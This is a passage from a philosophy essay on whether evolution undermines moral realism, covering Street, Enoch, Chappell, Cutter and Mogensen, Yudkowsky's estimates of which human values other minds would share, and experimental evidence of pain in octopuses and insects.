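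He also doubts that evolutionary explanations undermine all theories of well-being equally. Selection would easily lead people to value pleasure, and almost as easily to value getting what they want. It is harder to see why selection would lead them to think that the best life consists of celibate communion with God or the ascetic contemplation of deep truths. So if we should distrust a belief because selection explains it, hedonism is one of the first theories we should distrust.

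Utilitarians can try to defend the belief that suffering is bad, but Kahane argues that each defense also protects partiality. They might say that reason independently supports the belief, but many parents would say the same of their belief that they may put their own children first. They might follow Skarsaune and assume that pain is bad to show that selection led people to the truth about it, but defenders of partiality could start from their own convictions in the same way. Or they might give up realism, in which case evolved beliefs would have no independent truth to miss. That would protect partiality too, and it would make strict impartiality hard to defend, because most people's attitudes are partial.

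Kahane suspects that many people would prefer to give up realism if realists could keep impartiality only by giving up the claim that pain is bad. In an earlier paper, *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Kahane makes the related point that using evolution against particular moral beliefs presupposes objective truths about value, and conflicts with the more sweeping arguments of Street and the philosopher Richard Joyce.

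Kahane concludes only that the evolutionary argument can't discredit partiality while leaving the badness of suffering untouched. This doesn't show that suffering isn't bad, or that people have no reason to think it is. The parallel would fail if pain's badness could be defended in a way that partiality couldn't. Analytic hedonism is the most obvious candidate for such a defence, since people feel their pains but don't seem to feel, in the same way, that their own children matter more than others. Bartle also argues that realists who are hedonistic utilitarians can escape evolutionary debunking. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, Bramble (2017) likewise resists the claim that evolution discredits ordinary beliefs about well-being. By contrast, Delon, in *Strangers to ourselves*, draws on Nietzsche to debunk the attitudes behind Parfit's view that suffering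 is bad in itself.

### Deciding what to do under uncertainty

*Evolution, Utilitarianism, and Normative Uncertainty* (Mogensen and MacAskill, 2022) argues that even if the evolutionary argument should make people less confident that pain is bad, this often makes no difference to what people should do. A debunking argument may justify less confidence in a belief, but it can't justify zero confidence, partly because the argument itself may be unsound. Someone unsure which moral theory is true should score how choiceworthy each option is under each theory, weight the scores by her confidence in the theories, and choose the option with the highest total.

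In Mogensen and MacAskill's example, a villain tells a woman that he will electrocute two people unless she electrocutes a third. Utilitarianism favours electrocuting the third person, because fewer people suffer. A deontological theory, on which it is wrong to harm one person to save others, favours refusing. If pain doesn't matter, neither theory favours either option. They assign these scores for illustration.

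| | Deontology, pain is bad | Utilitarianism, pain is bad | Either theory, pain doesn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrocute one | 5 | 25 | 15 |
| Refuse | 25 | 5 | 15 |

At first she is sure that pain is bad and 70% confident in deontology. Electrocuting one person scores 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 25 = 11 and refusing scores 19, so she should refuse. She then encounters an evolutionary argument against deontology that reverses her confidence in the two theories, so electrocuting now scores 19 and refusing scores 11.

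Next she learns of Kahane's objection, and her confidence that pain is bad falls to 30%. Electrocuting scores 0.3 × 19 + 0.7 × 15 = 16.2, and refusing scores 0.3 × 11 + 0.7 × 15 = 13.8, so she should still electrocute one person to spare two. If pain doesn't matter, both options score 15, so only the possibility that it does matter can favor one of them. She should make the same choice even if she is only 1% confident that pain is bad.

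The result can change when something other than well-being is at stake. A deontologist may think that electrocuting someone without their consent violates their rights even if it does them no harm. Suppose that, if pain doesn't matter, electrocuting scores 10 and refusing scores 20 under deontology. At 30% confidence that pain is bad, electrocuting scores higher overall, by 15.15 to 14.85. At 10% confidence, refusing scores higher, by 15.95 to 14.05, as it does at any confidence below about 27%. Mogensen and MacAskill accept that doubts about pain will matter in some decisions of this kind.

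*Is It a Coincidence That Humans Care About Pleasure and Suffering?* also addresses the worry that someone who loses confidence that pain is bad should become more confident that it is good. It argues that she should mostly move towards thinking pain doesn't matter. Nobody thinks that having an odd number of hairs on one's left shin is good or bad in itself. People hold this view because it is simpler not to suppose that such things matter, not because selection gave it to them. The paper argues that the same preference for simplicity applies to pain once we set aside the evolved belief that it is bad.

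A more serious objection is that selection may also explain utilitarianism. People may have reached it by reasoning outwards from an evolved concern for family and neighbours. Mogensen and MacAskill answer that ordinary morality is closer to those evolved attitudes, so it should lose more credibility, and utilitarianism would still gain relative to its rivals. This is less convincing than their reply about pain. If people accept utilitarianism only because they extended an earlier belief, and they lose their reason for that belief, it isn't clear why the extension should keep more support than the belief it came from.

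Their method also guides action without restoring any belief. A nurse who thought there was only a 30% chance that pain was bad could have good reason to spend her life relieving it, while still thinking that pain probably didn't matter.

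## Whether a realist can explain the match or accept it as luck

A nurse who relieves pain while thinking that it probably doesn't matter has a sensible policy, but most realists want to go further and say that pain really is bad, that parents really should feed their children, and that people have mostly got such things right. If Street is correct that selection did not favour value judgements for being true, a realist who says this can either look for something that indirectly connects evolved judgements with the truth or admit that humanity was lucky.

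### Survival as the connection

The philosopher David Enoch mostly tries to explain the match. As Hopster reports in *Striking coincidences* (2019), Enoch argues that selection favoured judgements that promoted survival, and that survival is at least somewhat good. These judgements will then tend to support something good, so they will tend to be true.

A mother believes that she should feed her son. She believes it partly because feeding children keeps them alive, and parents who thought otherwise left few descendants. Enoch thinks her belief is also true partly because feeding her son keeps him alive, and his survival is good. On this account, survival is a third factor that helps to explain both the belief and its truth, though neither explains the other. This explanation suits non-naturalists like Enoch because it doesn't require facts about value to cause anything. Skarsaune's argument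 about pleasure has the same form, and other realists have used well-being or the moral code of a society as the third factor.

Enoch claims only that people are somewhat more likely to be right than wrong about value. That could be enough, because even a small advantage over chance can grow when people check several independent judgements against each other.

Hopster doubts that survival gives people even this advantage. Killing a rival's young, exploiting other people and cheating the group can all help an animal survive and reproduce, so selection could favour creatures that approved of them. Only a small part of what promotes survival is also right. Enoch could reply that survival is good whoever survives, which would condemn killing a rival's young. But selection favours whatever spreads an animal's own genes, often at the expense of other animals' survival. The survival that selection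 promotes therefore only partly overlaps with the survival that is good, and Enoch has to explain why human judgements fell mostly inside the overlap. He could add more third factors, but Hopster thinks they would look ad hoc unless a wider theory of value justified them.

### Assuming that survival is good

Enoch's explanation also relies on the value judgement that survival is good. A reader who doubts evolved beliefs about value should presumably doubt this one too, since selection would lead almost any reflective creature to hold it. Street calls explanations of this kind "trivially question-begging".

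Parfit thought that Street was asking for something impossible. He imagined a whimsical despot who orders people to show that a clock is right without assuming anything about what time it is. Nobody could do it, but their failure wouldn't show that the clock was wrong. Berker and the philosopher Katia Vavova make similar points. Berker holds that people can check their senses only by using their senses. If people may not use a faculty to defend it, they can't defend any basic faculty, and they are left doubting everything.

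Street answers that the two cases are circular in different ways. The defence of eyesight is "ultimately" question-begging because it relies on the senses, but it also explains in detail how people come to see what is in front of them. She thinks non-naturalist realists have no such explanation of how people come to know what is good.

I think Street is right that there is a difference, and it shows in how easily each defence could have failed. Scientists who study vision with their own eyes have found blind spots and illusions, and they might have found that human sight was hopeless. Enoch's explanation could have failed much less easily. Suppose a species evolved to prize victory over rivals. One of its philosophers could say that selection favoured judgements that led to victory, that victory is at least somewhat good, and that the species' judgements therefore tend to be true. If almost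 any species can defend its values this way, the defence gives little reason to trust any species' values.

Hopster takes a position between the two sides. If realists had no account of how people learn about value, they would seem to have added the premise that survival is good only to escape Street's challenge. But several realists say they have one, and he thinks Street would have to examine those accounts before dismissing them.

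### Whether a common explanation is enough

Bhogal thinks a realist may assume that people's moral beliefs are mostly true, just as someone who wants to show that two clocks agree for a reason may start by assuming that they agree. But he objects that survival could explain both the beliefs and the moral truths while their agreement remained a coincidence.

According to Bhogal, a match is a coincidence when its best explanation only repeats the explanations of the particular things that match. In his example, two people toss coins every day and the results always agree. Tracing every toss back to the Big Bang would explain how each coin fell, but not why they agreed. If both people were highly skilled at tossing coins and were working through the same list of heads and tails, the list and the skill would explain the agreement without describing any single toss.

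He finds the same pattern in cosmology. Faint radiation fills the universe, and its temperature is almost the same everywhere, about 2.725 degrees above absolute zero. Some versions of the Big Bang theory don't include inflation, a very early burst of rapid expansion. On those versions, some regions were always too far apart to exchange heat, but the state of the universe just after the Big Bang would still explain the temperatures of them all. Cosmologists nevertheless regarded the matching temperatures as a coincidence on those versions, and as a powerful reason to reject them.

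Bhogal thinks third-factor explanations fail for the same reason. They explain why the mother believes she should feed her son, and why she should feed him, and then offer the two together as an explanation of the match.

This seems too harsh about the mother's particular beliefs. If survival is good, a realist can give a single explanation of why people are right to feed children, shelter them from the cold and keep them away from cliffs. The explanation is that selection made people approve of what keeps children alive, and keeping children alive is good. The evolutionary explanation of the sex ratio covers 82 years of London births in much the same way.

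Bhogal is more convincing about the principle itself. Selection favours survival because dead animals don't reproduce. If survival is good independently of anyone's attitudes, it is presumably good for some other reason. Mogensen points out that a realist could propose a further factor to explain why selection happened to promote the very thing that is good, but the same question would then arise about that factor. At some point the realist has to accept a match that nothing explains. The third factor has reduced many coincidences to one or a few, but the realist still has to decide what to say about those that remain.

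### Accepting the luck

A realist might say that people were lucky. Dworkin (1996), in *Objectivity and Truth*, opposes the idea that people's firmest convictions are only conventions or "badges of power". According to Hopster, Street treats him as the leading example of a realist who accepts luck. On Street's reading, he regards it as a "piece of luck" that the judgements people were caused to make match the true ones, and he doesn't explain the match further.

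Street replied in *Objectivity and Truth: You'd Better Rethink It* (2016), where she compares such a realist to a woman who insists that she has won the New York Lottery when her only reason for thinking so is that she bought a ticket. There are countless consistent systems of values, and causes might have led people to hold any of them. The realist believes that one system, or perhaps a few, is true and that hers is close to it. When asked why, she can only repeat that her values are true. Street concludes that, by the realist's own account, her values are probably not close to the true ones.

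The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell accepts that realists must think themselves lucky but denies that this should trouble them. He first questions the odds against them. A lottery ticket holder should think she has lost because she knows that every ticket has the same tiny chance of winning, but no such draw decided what is valuable. Chappell thinks it overwhelmingly more likely that pain is bad than that it is good, and he finds nothing in Street's argument that requires him to treat the two as equally likely.

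He also distinguishes two ways of being lucky. A man who correctly guesses the capital of Mongolia is lucky in his answer, and he shouldn't be confident in it. A woman who narrowly escaped growing up in a cult that taught its members to expect the future to be unlike the past is lucky in how she learned to reason, but that doesn't give her a reason to distrust her reasoning now. Chappell thinks people who believe pain is bad resemble the woman. They could easily have ended up with a worse outlook, and the right response is "thank goodness I didn't!"

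The second reply depends on the first. Suppose a man takes a thermometer from a box in which he knows 99 out of 100 are broken. If his works, he was lucky to pick that thermometer, rather than lucky in a particular reading, but he still shouldn't trust it until he has tested it. He differs from the woman who escaped the cult in knowing how many of the thermometers are broken and that he took one blindly. Chappell can say that nobody has comparable information about systems of values. Street thinks we have enough information, because there are a great many possible systems and selection did not depend on which was true.

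Chappell's third argument is less persuasive. If Street says that the realist *ought* to conclude that she has lost, even though the realist's own standards don't lead to that conclusion, Street seems to rely on an independent truth about what people ought to believe. A realist about reasons could reply that an argument against such truths can't depend on one. But Chappell acknowledges that Street means to use standards that realists already accept. Most realists do think they should give up a belief when they discover that only a fluke could have made it true.

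### Whether a basic judgement needs outside support

Street and Chappell mainly disagree about whether a person needs a reason from outside her values to keep trusting the most basic of them. Street thinks that once someone has learned how she came by her values, she needs a reason for trusting them that doesn't simply restate them. Chappell thinks that some judgements can be reasonable starting points, and that people should weigh Street's principle about luck against those judgements instead of letting it overrule them. He is more confident that it is wrong to torture someone for fun than of any general principle about which beliefs a person should keep after discovering that luck was involved.

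The lottery example supports Street's view partly because the woman's belief can be checked against something independent of it. The organisers announce the winning number, and until they do, every ticket seems equally likely to win, but no one will ever announce the right values. If people needed that kind of confirmation for every basic judgement, they would also have to stop trusting logic and memory, and they couldn't use Street's principle to reach any conclusion.

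A story by Dustin Crummett, which Cutter retells in *From Moral Realism to Axiarchism*, shows the danger of going too far the other way. All goblins have a strong intuition that there is a Judge, a being that couldn't have failed to exist and that rewards or punishes everyone after death. The Judge did not create the world and does nothing in it that could have caused the intuition. The goblins know this but still believe in the Judge. They will even explain that evolution gave them the intuition because goblins are naturally mischievous and can't cooperate unless they expect to be judged.

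The goblins could say everything that Chappell says. They could call themselves lucky to have evolved the right intuition, point out that chance did not decide whether there is a Judge, and insist that minds that sense the Judge are reliable. Yet it seems unreasonable for them to keep their belief once they understand where it came from.

Cutter concludes that a moral realist needs an account on which moral truths help to explain moral beliefs. He accepts that a belief can be reasonable even when the fact it concerns doesn't help to explain it. For example, it is reasonable to believe that the sun will rise tomorrow, although tomorrow's sunrise doesn't cause that belief. But people believe it because they have seen the sun rise many times, whereas the goblins have had no contact with the Judge or anything connected to him.

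Chappell could answer that the goblins started out too confident in the Judge, while it is reasonable to start out confident that agony is bad. Many people will agree, and I find it hard not to. But this is a judgement about which starting points are reasonable, and the goblins would judge differently. His position is consistent and may well be true, but it can't reassure somebody who already wonders whether human starting points are any better than the goblins'.

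### How unlikely the match would be

Street's lottery analogy works only if there are very many tickets. Hopster explains how people should judge a coincidence using the lightning that struck St Peter's Basilica on the evening of 11 February 2013, after Pope Benedict XVI had announced his resignation. Some people saw the strike as a sign from God. But lightning flashes about 40 times a second around the world, or roughly three and a half million times a day, so now and then a flash is bound to look meaningful. The strike is less astonishing when we compare it with all the other strikes that people would have found just as remarkable.

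Hopster argues that Street's case depends on her choice of reference class, the set of possibilities used for such a comparison. Street includes every imaginable system of values, even those on which nothing matters more than counting blades of grass, clasping one's hands, or counting to 78 and back. Nobody holds these values, but Street says that realists make them relevant by insisting that anyone who did hold them would be mistaken. A match would be extraordinarily lucky if the class is that large, but much less so if human values could have turned out in only a handful of ways.

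Realists have tried to narrow the range of value systems that could be true. William FitzPatrick says that a system devoted to clasping hands isn't an intelligible candidate for the truth about value. Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau claim that, for "beings like us in worlds like our own", some moral truths follow from moral concepts, so nobody who understood those concepts could consistently deny those truths. Micah Lott ties what is good for people to the kind of creature humans are, which rules out grass-counting.

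Hopster points out that each proposal needs a theory behind it. FitzPatrick can't just report that hand-clasping strikes him as absurd, because any creature would find some alien values absurd. He has to show that his kind of realism rules such values out, and explain why the remaining systems are close to the ones people were caused to hold. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau would still have to explain why humans ended up with moral concepts that fit the truth. Lott's proposal explains the most about the match, but only by making the truth about value depend on human nature, and Street would ask how he decided which features of human nature matter. So a realist can make the match look less lucky only by partly explaining it. Hopster concludes that the lottery argument doesn't defeat realism in general unless Street adds the Darwinian dilemma to it, though he thinks it is a problem for Enoch.

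Mogensen goes further and doubts that anyone can show the match is improbable. He agrees with Street that a realist must accept a coincidence, meaning that nothing explains why the direction of selection agrees with the truth. But not every coincidence is surprising. For example, the thirteenth digit of the mathematical constants π and *e* is 9 in both cases, counting the digit before the decimal point. Nothing connects these two facts, yet nobody who notices them thinks they must have made a mistake.

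To show that a match between human values and independent value would be surprising, Street needs to show that it was very unlikely. Mogensen thinks she could do this only by arguing as people do about the constants of physics. Those people note that very few of the values a constant could conceivably have had would permit life, and they treat all of these values as equally likely because they have no reason to expect one over another. Street can similarly note that evolution would have made people believe very few of the conceivable truths about value. If she treats all of these possible truths as equally likely, the chance of a match is tiny.

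Spreading probability evenly over everything conceivable leads to contradictions. Suppose a jug contains water and wine, and all we know is that there is between half as much and twice as much water as wine. If we treat every ratio of water to wine in that range as equally likely, the probability that there is no more water than wine is 1/3. If we instead treat every ratio of wine to water as equally likely, the probability is 2/3. Our evidence gives us no reason to prefer one ratio to the other.

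Values present the same problem. Before considering any evidence, the probability that parents should care for their children depends on which alternatives we count. If the only alternative is that they shouldn't, the probability is one in two. Cutter mentions other possibilities: perhaps parents should kill their children, surround them with a circle of leaves, turn them into paperclips, or live between seven and nine miles away from them. Counting those four alongside caring makes it one in five, and adding enough others could make it one in a million.

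There may also be no limit to the possibilities. The strength of gravity could conceivably be any positive number. That range contains infinitely many intervals of equal size, and if they are all equally probable, each must have a probability of zero, because any larger probability would eventually add up to more than 1. Every finite range then has a probability of zero, so it is no more surprising for gravity to fall within a narrow range that permits life than within an enormous one. If the conceivable truths about value are unlimited too, we get the absurd result that selection was just as unlikely to make one in a thousand of our values correct as to make nearly all of them correct. Mogensen admits that it isn't clear how to measure the size of a set of possible moralities, but he thinks this is a problem for anyone who says the match was improbable.

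He also thinks people need less of a match than Street suggests. In an example he takes from the philosopher Michael Huemer, a detective has six reports of the number plate on a getaway car. Two independent witnesses say X7841A, and the other four each give a completely different number. She should believe the two who agree, even though this means most witnesses were wrong. In the same way, people could begin with mostly false values and arrive at mostly true ones by keeping those that support each other.

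The detective example is an exception to the rule that checking values against each other helps only if most of them are right. That rule holds for yes-or-no questions, where two mistaken people automatically agree. With millions of possible number plates, two mistaken witnesses will hardly ever give the same one. But the detective can trust the witnesses' agreement only because they didn't confer. Human moral intuitions have a common source in selection and upbringing, so mistaken ones could easily agree. The example therefore shows that people could correct mostly mistaken starting values, but not that they have done so.

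Mogensen's argument makes it hard to maintain that, if realism is true, our values almost certainly fail to match the truths about value. What we know about evolution gives us no reason to expect a match, but it doesn't follow that we should expect a mismatch. Whether people may keep trusting their values in that situation depends on whether basic judgements need outside support, which is what Street and Chappell disagree about.

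### A world ordered to the good

Cutter would rather not rely on luck, because he finds it hard to believe that people have mostly true moral beliefs by accident. He also finds moral realism too plausible to give up, since he thinks it obvious that torturing cats for fun would be wrong even if everybody approved of it after careful thought. He suggests that realists instead give up metaphysical naturalism, the belief that there is nothing beyond the natural world and no purpose built into it. Many realists hold this belief even though they don't identify value with anything natural.

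Cutter instead proposes axiarchism, the view that the world is the way it is, at least in some basic respects, because it is good for it to be that way. The most familiar version involves God. Creatures that can recognise what is right and act on it are valuable, so a good God would have a reason to make some. God might have nudged evolution toward such creatures at important moments, or might have chosen laws and starting conditions that led to them without further help.

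Other versions don't involve God. Cutter reports that Thomas Nagel suggests in *Mind and Cosmos* (2012) that some fundamental laws of nature are purposive, so that the universe tends towards valuable outcomes such as creatures that can recognise value. Parfit and John Leslie considered whether it might be a basic truth that the world is a certain way because it is good for it to be that way.

If one of these views is correct, it is no accident that evolved values are roughly right. Cutter thinks the realist also needs the truth to play some part in explaining the beliefs. A belief can be explained by the truth and still depend on luck. If a spy guesses the combination of a safe and reads the documents inside, the documents explain his beliefs about them, but he was very lucky to open the safe. Cutter suggests that God directly perceives that people should keep their promises, and therefore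 designs human minds so that it seems that way to them. The moral truth would then explain God's belief, which would help to explain ours. A purposive law has no beliefs, so Nagel's version would need some other connection, such as a human power to perceive moral truths directly.

Cutter also considers the possibility that God gave people some of their moral feelings as commands. A government can make it wrong to drive on the left by requiring everyone to drive on the right. In the same way, an inborn sense that something is forbidden could help make it wrong, if God put it there for people to obey. Like antirealism, this view lets human psychology determine some of what is right. It differs from antirealism in holding that torture would be wrong even if God had not forbidden it, and that people have to obey God's commands only if there is an independent duty to obey a legitimate authority.

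All of these explanations have to assume that the world's purpose is good, and that assumption itself needs explaining. Cutter observes that a designer who cared only about producing spaghetti would give us no reason to expect creatures with accurate moral beliefs. To explain why the purpose is good, he says that goodness seems a simpler and less arbitrary foundation for the world than spaghetti. But a world aimed at what is bad would be about as simple, and hundreds of millions of years of animal suffering are easier to reconcile with that than with a world aimed at the good.

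The record of human morality is also a difficulty. Cutter cites the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, who thinks that typical human beings have seen nothing wrong with genocide, and that people today reject it because of the cultural influence of Christianity. If people were being guided towards moral truth, they took a very long time to reach such an important one. *A Moral Fine-Tuning Argument* (2023), another argument for God from people's ability to tell right from wrong, stresses that this ability is imperfect and that theists needn't explain a perfect one. This concession makes the theory easier to defend but weakens the case for it, because a moral sense that is often wrong would be less surprising in a world without purpose than a reliable one would be.

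A more basic problem with treating the match as evidence for God or for purposive laws is that nobody has seen that human values match independent value, whereas everyone could see that lightning had struck St Peter's. As Hopster notes, realists conjecture the match. People do approve of their own values, but almost any reflective species would, so their approval does little to show that there is a match to explain.

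Cutter says it would be artificial to treat moral realism and people's moral knowledge as data for a theory of the universe to explain. He is trying to make his beliefs fit together, and he expects his argument to persuade only people who are more confident of moral realism than they are that the world has no purpose. Someone who is more confident that the world has no purpose can accept the same connection and use it to argue against moral realism. The philosopher Matthew Bedke, whom Cutter quotes, objects to one form of realism, arguing that reliable moral beliefs would require "something like a god rigging the ethical facts and the causal order".

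## Which values other evolved agents would share

A god or a purposive law that guided humans towards true values might have guided other species too. Even without guidance, selection could lead separate species to some of the same values, because many of them face the same problems. They are more likely to share an aversion to damage, which every animal has to avoid, than an enjoyment of jokes.

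### Yudkowsky's estimates

In the exchange where Hanson asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky, Yudkowsky estimated how likely other minds were to share three human traits. He gave one set of estimates for an evolved alien species and another for a paperclip-maximising machine produced by self-improving code or careless programmers.

| | Evolved alien species | Paperclip-maximising machine |
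|---|---|---|
| Something like pleasure and pain | High | Medium |
| A human kind of boredom, which wants a steady supply of novelty | Medium | Low |
| A sense of humour | Low | Low |

Yudkowsky made these judgements informally, without numbers, and a reader complained that he had made clear what he thought but not why.

His reason for the first estimate was that natural selection would arrive at reinforcement learning more easily than at consequentialism, by which he meant choosing actions by working out their results. An animal can learn from a sting without being able to foresee one, and on Earth brains that learn from reward came long before brains that plan. Programmers could build a planner directly, which is presumably why he thought the machine was less likely to have anything like pain.

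This is a good reason to expect a signal that functions like pain, but the signal might not hurt. The simulated animals that learned to alternate between food and water had such a signal, and nobody thinks they felt thirsty. Real animals only distantly related to humans are a better test.

### Octopuses that changed their minds about a room

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived well over 500 million years ago. In *Behavioral and neurophysiological evidence suggests affective pain experience in octopus*, Crook (2021) took a test used to study lasting pain in rats and mice and adapted it for pygmy octopuses with bodies about 14 millimetres long. Each octopus spent 15 minutes exploring a tank with a spotted chamber at one end and a striped one at the other, and Crook recorded which chamber it preferred.

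The next day she injected dilute acetic acid under the skin of one arm and confined the octopus to its preferred chamber for 20 minutes. About five hours later, she let it roam again. The eight octopuses injected with acid avoided the chamber they had preferred. Seven others injected with only salt water showed no clear change.

Crook injected other octopuses with acid before their time in the preferred chamber, then with the local anaesthetic lidocaine before they spent 20 minutes in the other chamber. They came to prefer this second chamber. Lidocaine didn't have this effect on octopuses that had received salt water instead of acid, so the drug was apparently not pleasant in itself. Crook also recorded from the nerves between the arms and the brain. These nerves kept firing for more than half an hour after an injection of acid, and lidocaine quickly stopped the firing.

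A reflex can't explain this behaviour. *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs* (Schnell, Browning and colleagues) describes an experiment in which severed octopus arms pulled away from pinches and acid but not from a gentle touch. A severed arm can evidently react to harm without a brain, but it can't remember a room and avoid it hours later.

The neuroscientist Edgar Walters, who had given Crook feedback on the work, thought it more careful than any earlier test on an invertebrate, according to Scientific American's *Octopus 'Teachers' Demonstrate They Feel Emotional Pain*. But Schnell and colleagues found that the test of relief lacked a control group that received acid and then salt water instead of lidocaine. In a tank with two end chambers, an octopus that avoids one will tend to end up in the other. The octopuses may therefore have been avoiding the chamber where their arm stung, without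 valuing the relief they got in the other.

Schnell and colleagues assess animals on eight criteria for sentience, the capacity to have pleasant or unpleasant feelings. The criteria include having nerve cells that detect harm, weighing harm against reward, and tending wounds. Octopuses meet seven, cuttlefish and squid four, and nautiluses one. The low scores reflect a lack of research rather than failed tests.

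*Designing Brains for Pain* makes a sceptical case about octopus pain from experiments in which researchers removed parts of the animals' brains. Without one region, octopuses still swim away from harm and can still learn by sight to avoid a shock. If pain drives all of this behaviour, several regions must each produce pain separately, which the paper finds unlikely given their wiring. The objection has some force, but it assumes that scientists know what wiring pain requires. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* gives a reason for caution about such inferences, at least from the large-scale layout of a brain. Chimpanzees have the two brain areas that humans use to produce and understand speech, but they don't talk.

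### Bees, crickets and flies

Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, tested whether bees would put up with heat for better food. They let 41 bees, one at a time, choose among four feeders. Two always held a 40% sugar solution. The other two held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group, and each pair had its own colour. After each bee had made several feeding trips, the researchers heated the pair that always held 40% to 55 °C, hot enough to harm a bee.

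When all four feeders held 40% sugar, bees took half their feeds from the first pair when it was unheated and about 30% when it was hot. They went to the hot feeders more when the cool ones held weaker solutions. The sugar concentration in the cool pair also affected their choices more when the other pair was hot. This last result is the evidence of a trade-off, but it is not overwhelming, because chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 4% of the time.

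The bees also seemed to use memory. They landed on a feeder without drinking about 2.5 times on average on their first trip and about once on their last, apparently because they had learned which colours to visit. Their brains must therefore have weighed remembered heat against remembered sugar. Gibbons and colleagues call this consistent with a capacity for pain but "not a formal proof". A simple program could make the same trade-off by subtracting a penalty for heat from a score for sugar.

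Since then, researchers have found more of the evidence that sceptics had asked for. In 2017, *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* reported that injured bees, offered sugar water with and without morphine, did not shift towards the morphine. The paper suggested looking for trade-offs instead, and noted that nobody had reported bees persistently grooming an injured body part. Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues (2024) reported in *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* that bumblebees protect themselves after a harmful stimulus.

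Crickets also tend injuries. In Down To Earth's *370 billion crickets are farmed for food every year*, the biologist Thomas White and the philosopher Kate Lynch describe an experiment with 80 house crickets. Each cricket went through three conditions in random order: a touch on one antenna with a probe at 65 °C, a touch with the same probe unheated, and no touch. Observers who didn't know which treatment a cricket had received scored ten minutes of film. After the hot probe, crickets were more than twice as likely to groom that antenna and spent about four times as long doing it. They directed their grooming mainly at the heated side and gradually stopped over several minutes, much as a person does when rubbing a burned hand.

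According to ScienceAlert's *Crickets Respond to Injuries in a Way That Suggests They Feel Pain*, flies and cockroaches have met six of the eight criteria, and bees, wasps and ants four. *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates* describes research on lasting moods in flies. In one set of experiments, one fly could stop a series of shocks by its behaviour, while a second fly had no control over its shocks. The flies without control moved less, and eventually stopped trying to escape even after the shocks had ended. Flies shaken for long periods lost interest in sweet food and courtship but still reacted normally to light. Their brains had less serotonin and dopamine, and antidepressants reversed the change.

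Some results fit less well. In *Effects of Acetic Acid and Morphine in Shore Crabs, Carcinus maenas*, Barr and Elwood (2024) injected acid into one leg of each crab. The crabs rubbed the leg and held it off the floor, and some cast it off. Morphine didn't reduce any of these responses, although we would expect it to if crabs felt pain through the same chemistry as people. Crabs might feel pain through a different chemistry, or they might not feel pain at all.

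### From avoidance to felt pain

None of these experiments measures feeling directly. Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, note that an animal may avoid something because of fear, learning or a reflex rather than pain. For each kind of evidence, if an artificial system could do the same thing without any separate sign of experience, they count the behaviour as evidence of information processing but not as enough to show feeling.

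That is a strict standard. An engineer could probably build a robot that stayed out of rooms where it had been damaged, accepted some heat for a better battery charge, and wiped a dented panel for several minutes. A dog that limps and whimpers would not clearly meet the standard either, if we could judge only by its behaviour. People are confident that dogs feel pain largely because dogs and humans have similar brains, inherited from common ancestors.

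It is hard to find out whether pain evolves repeatedly. We can be surer that an animal feels pain the more closely its nervous system resembles a human one, but the animal is then also more likely to have inherited that capacity from an ancestor it shares with humans. Pain in a very different animal would be better evidence of convergence, but it is harder to tell whether such an animal feels any.

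### How independent the lineages are

Finding the same values in a second species that had evolved them separately would be strong evidence of convergence, as the earlier calculation with 1,000 value systems showed. Octopuses and insects are only partly separate from humans in this way. Sinmez and colleagues report that at least 30 systems of neuropeptides (small signalling molecules) go back to the common ancestor of humans, octopuses and insects. The electrical channels that nerve cells use to fire are older than animals. Flies and people both use serotonin and dopamine, which is part of why the antidepressant results in flies are striking, but also a reason not to count flies as an independent case.

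Octopuses and insects are also more closely related to each other than either is to humans. If their shared ancestor already felt something like pain, the octopus and bee experiments are both evidence of a single evolutionary origin.

Other traits do seem to have evolved independently. The common ancestor probably had a very simple nervous system, and large brains evolved separately in octopuses and vertebrates. Schnell and colleagues cite researchers who found similar networks for learning and memory in octopuses and mammals, and who attribute the similarity to convergent evolution. So there is fairly good evidence that selection has more than once produced brains that learn flexibly what to avoid. Nobody knows whether felt pain also evolved more than once, because nobody knows whether the common ancestor felt pain or whether octopuses and insects feel it now.

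An alien would share none of this ancestry, so the animals on Earth add only modest support to Yudkowsky's first estimate. It still rests mainly on his argument that learning from reward is easy to evolve, which seems sound. An evolved alien is very likely to have states that push it away from damage and teach it to avoid further damage. But whether those states would feel bad is harder to judge, because it depends on how feelings are linked to behaviour, which is disputed.

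Like humans, an alien that feels pain would want its own pain to stop, but it could find quite different things painful and so avoid different things. A creature with gills would find air painful, and one adapted to a very cold moon might experience a warm bath as a burn.

### Novelty and humour

Yudkowsky based his medium estimate for boredom on the tendency of many kinds of nervous systems to stop responding to what stays the same. Humans have turned this tendency into something they value. He thought an alien species could do the same but might well not.

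Exploring is useful to almost any animal that can learn. Suppose a forager knows a patch that yields five berries a day. A second patch has a one in four chance of yielding ten a day, and otherwise yields none. If she has *n* days left, staying put gives her 5*n* berries. If she spends a day trying the new patch and goes back when it turns out to be empty, she can expect

(1/4 × 10*n*) + (3/4 × 5(*n* − 1)) = 6.25*n* − 3.75.

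That is more than 5*n* whenever she has more than three days left. Selection should therefore favour some curiosity in any animal that lives long enough to use what it learns.

A creature that wanted only berries would explore a little and then eat from the best patch forever, since it would have no reason to revisit the others for variety. Yudkowsky expected most machines with a fixed goal to behave like this. A reader replied that an animal that keeps exploring might evolve more easily than one that explores for a while and stops. A lasting taste for novelty could also help an animal by making it keep sampling patches, since one that was empty last month may be full today. How much an alien species liked novelty would then depend on how much its ancestors' environment changed.

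There is no such argument for expecting other evolved agents to have humour. Chimpanzees pant in a way that sounds like laughter when tickled, but they are close relatives of humans and so don't count as a separate case. The reader who wanted Yudkowsky's reasons also asked what humour had to do with whether a civilisation was interesting. Humour does illustrate how much two species could differ even if they shared basic values, since aliens might hate pain and love discovery but find nothing funny.

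### Helping relatives

An animal that lives alone can have all the values discussed so far. Concern for others needs a further explanation, and the most general one is the rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour* (1964). Selection favours a gene for helping when

*rb* > *c*,

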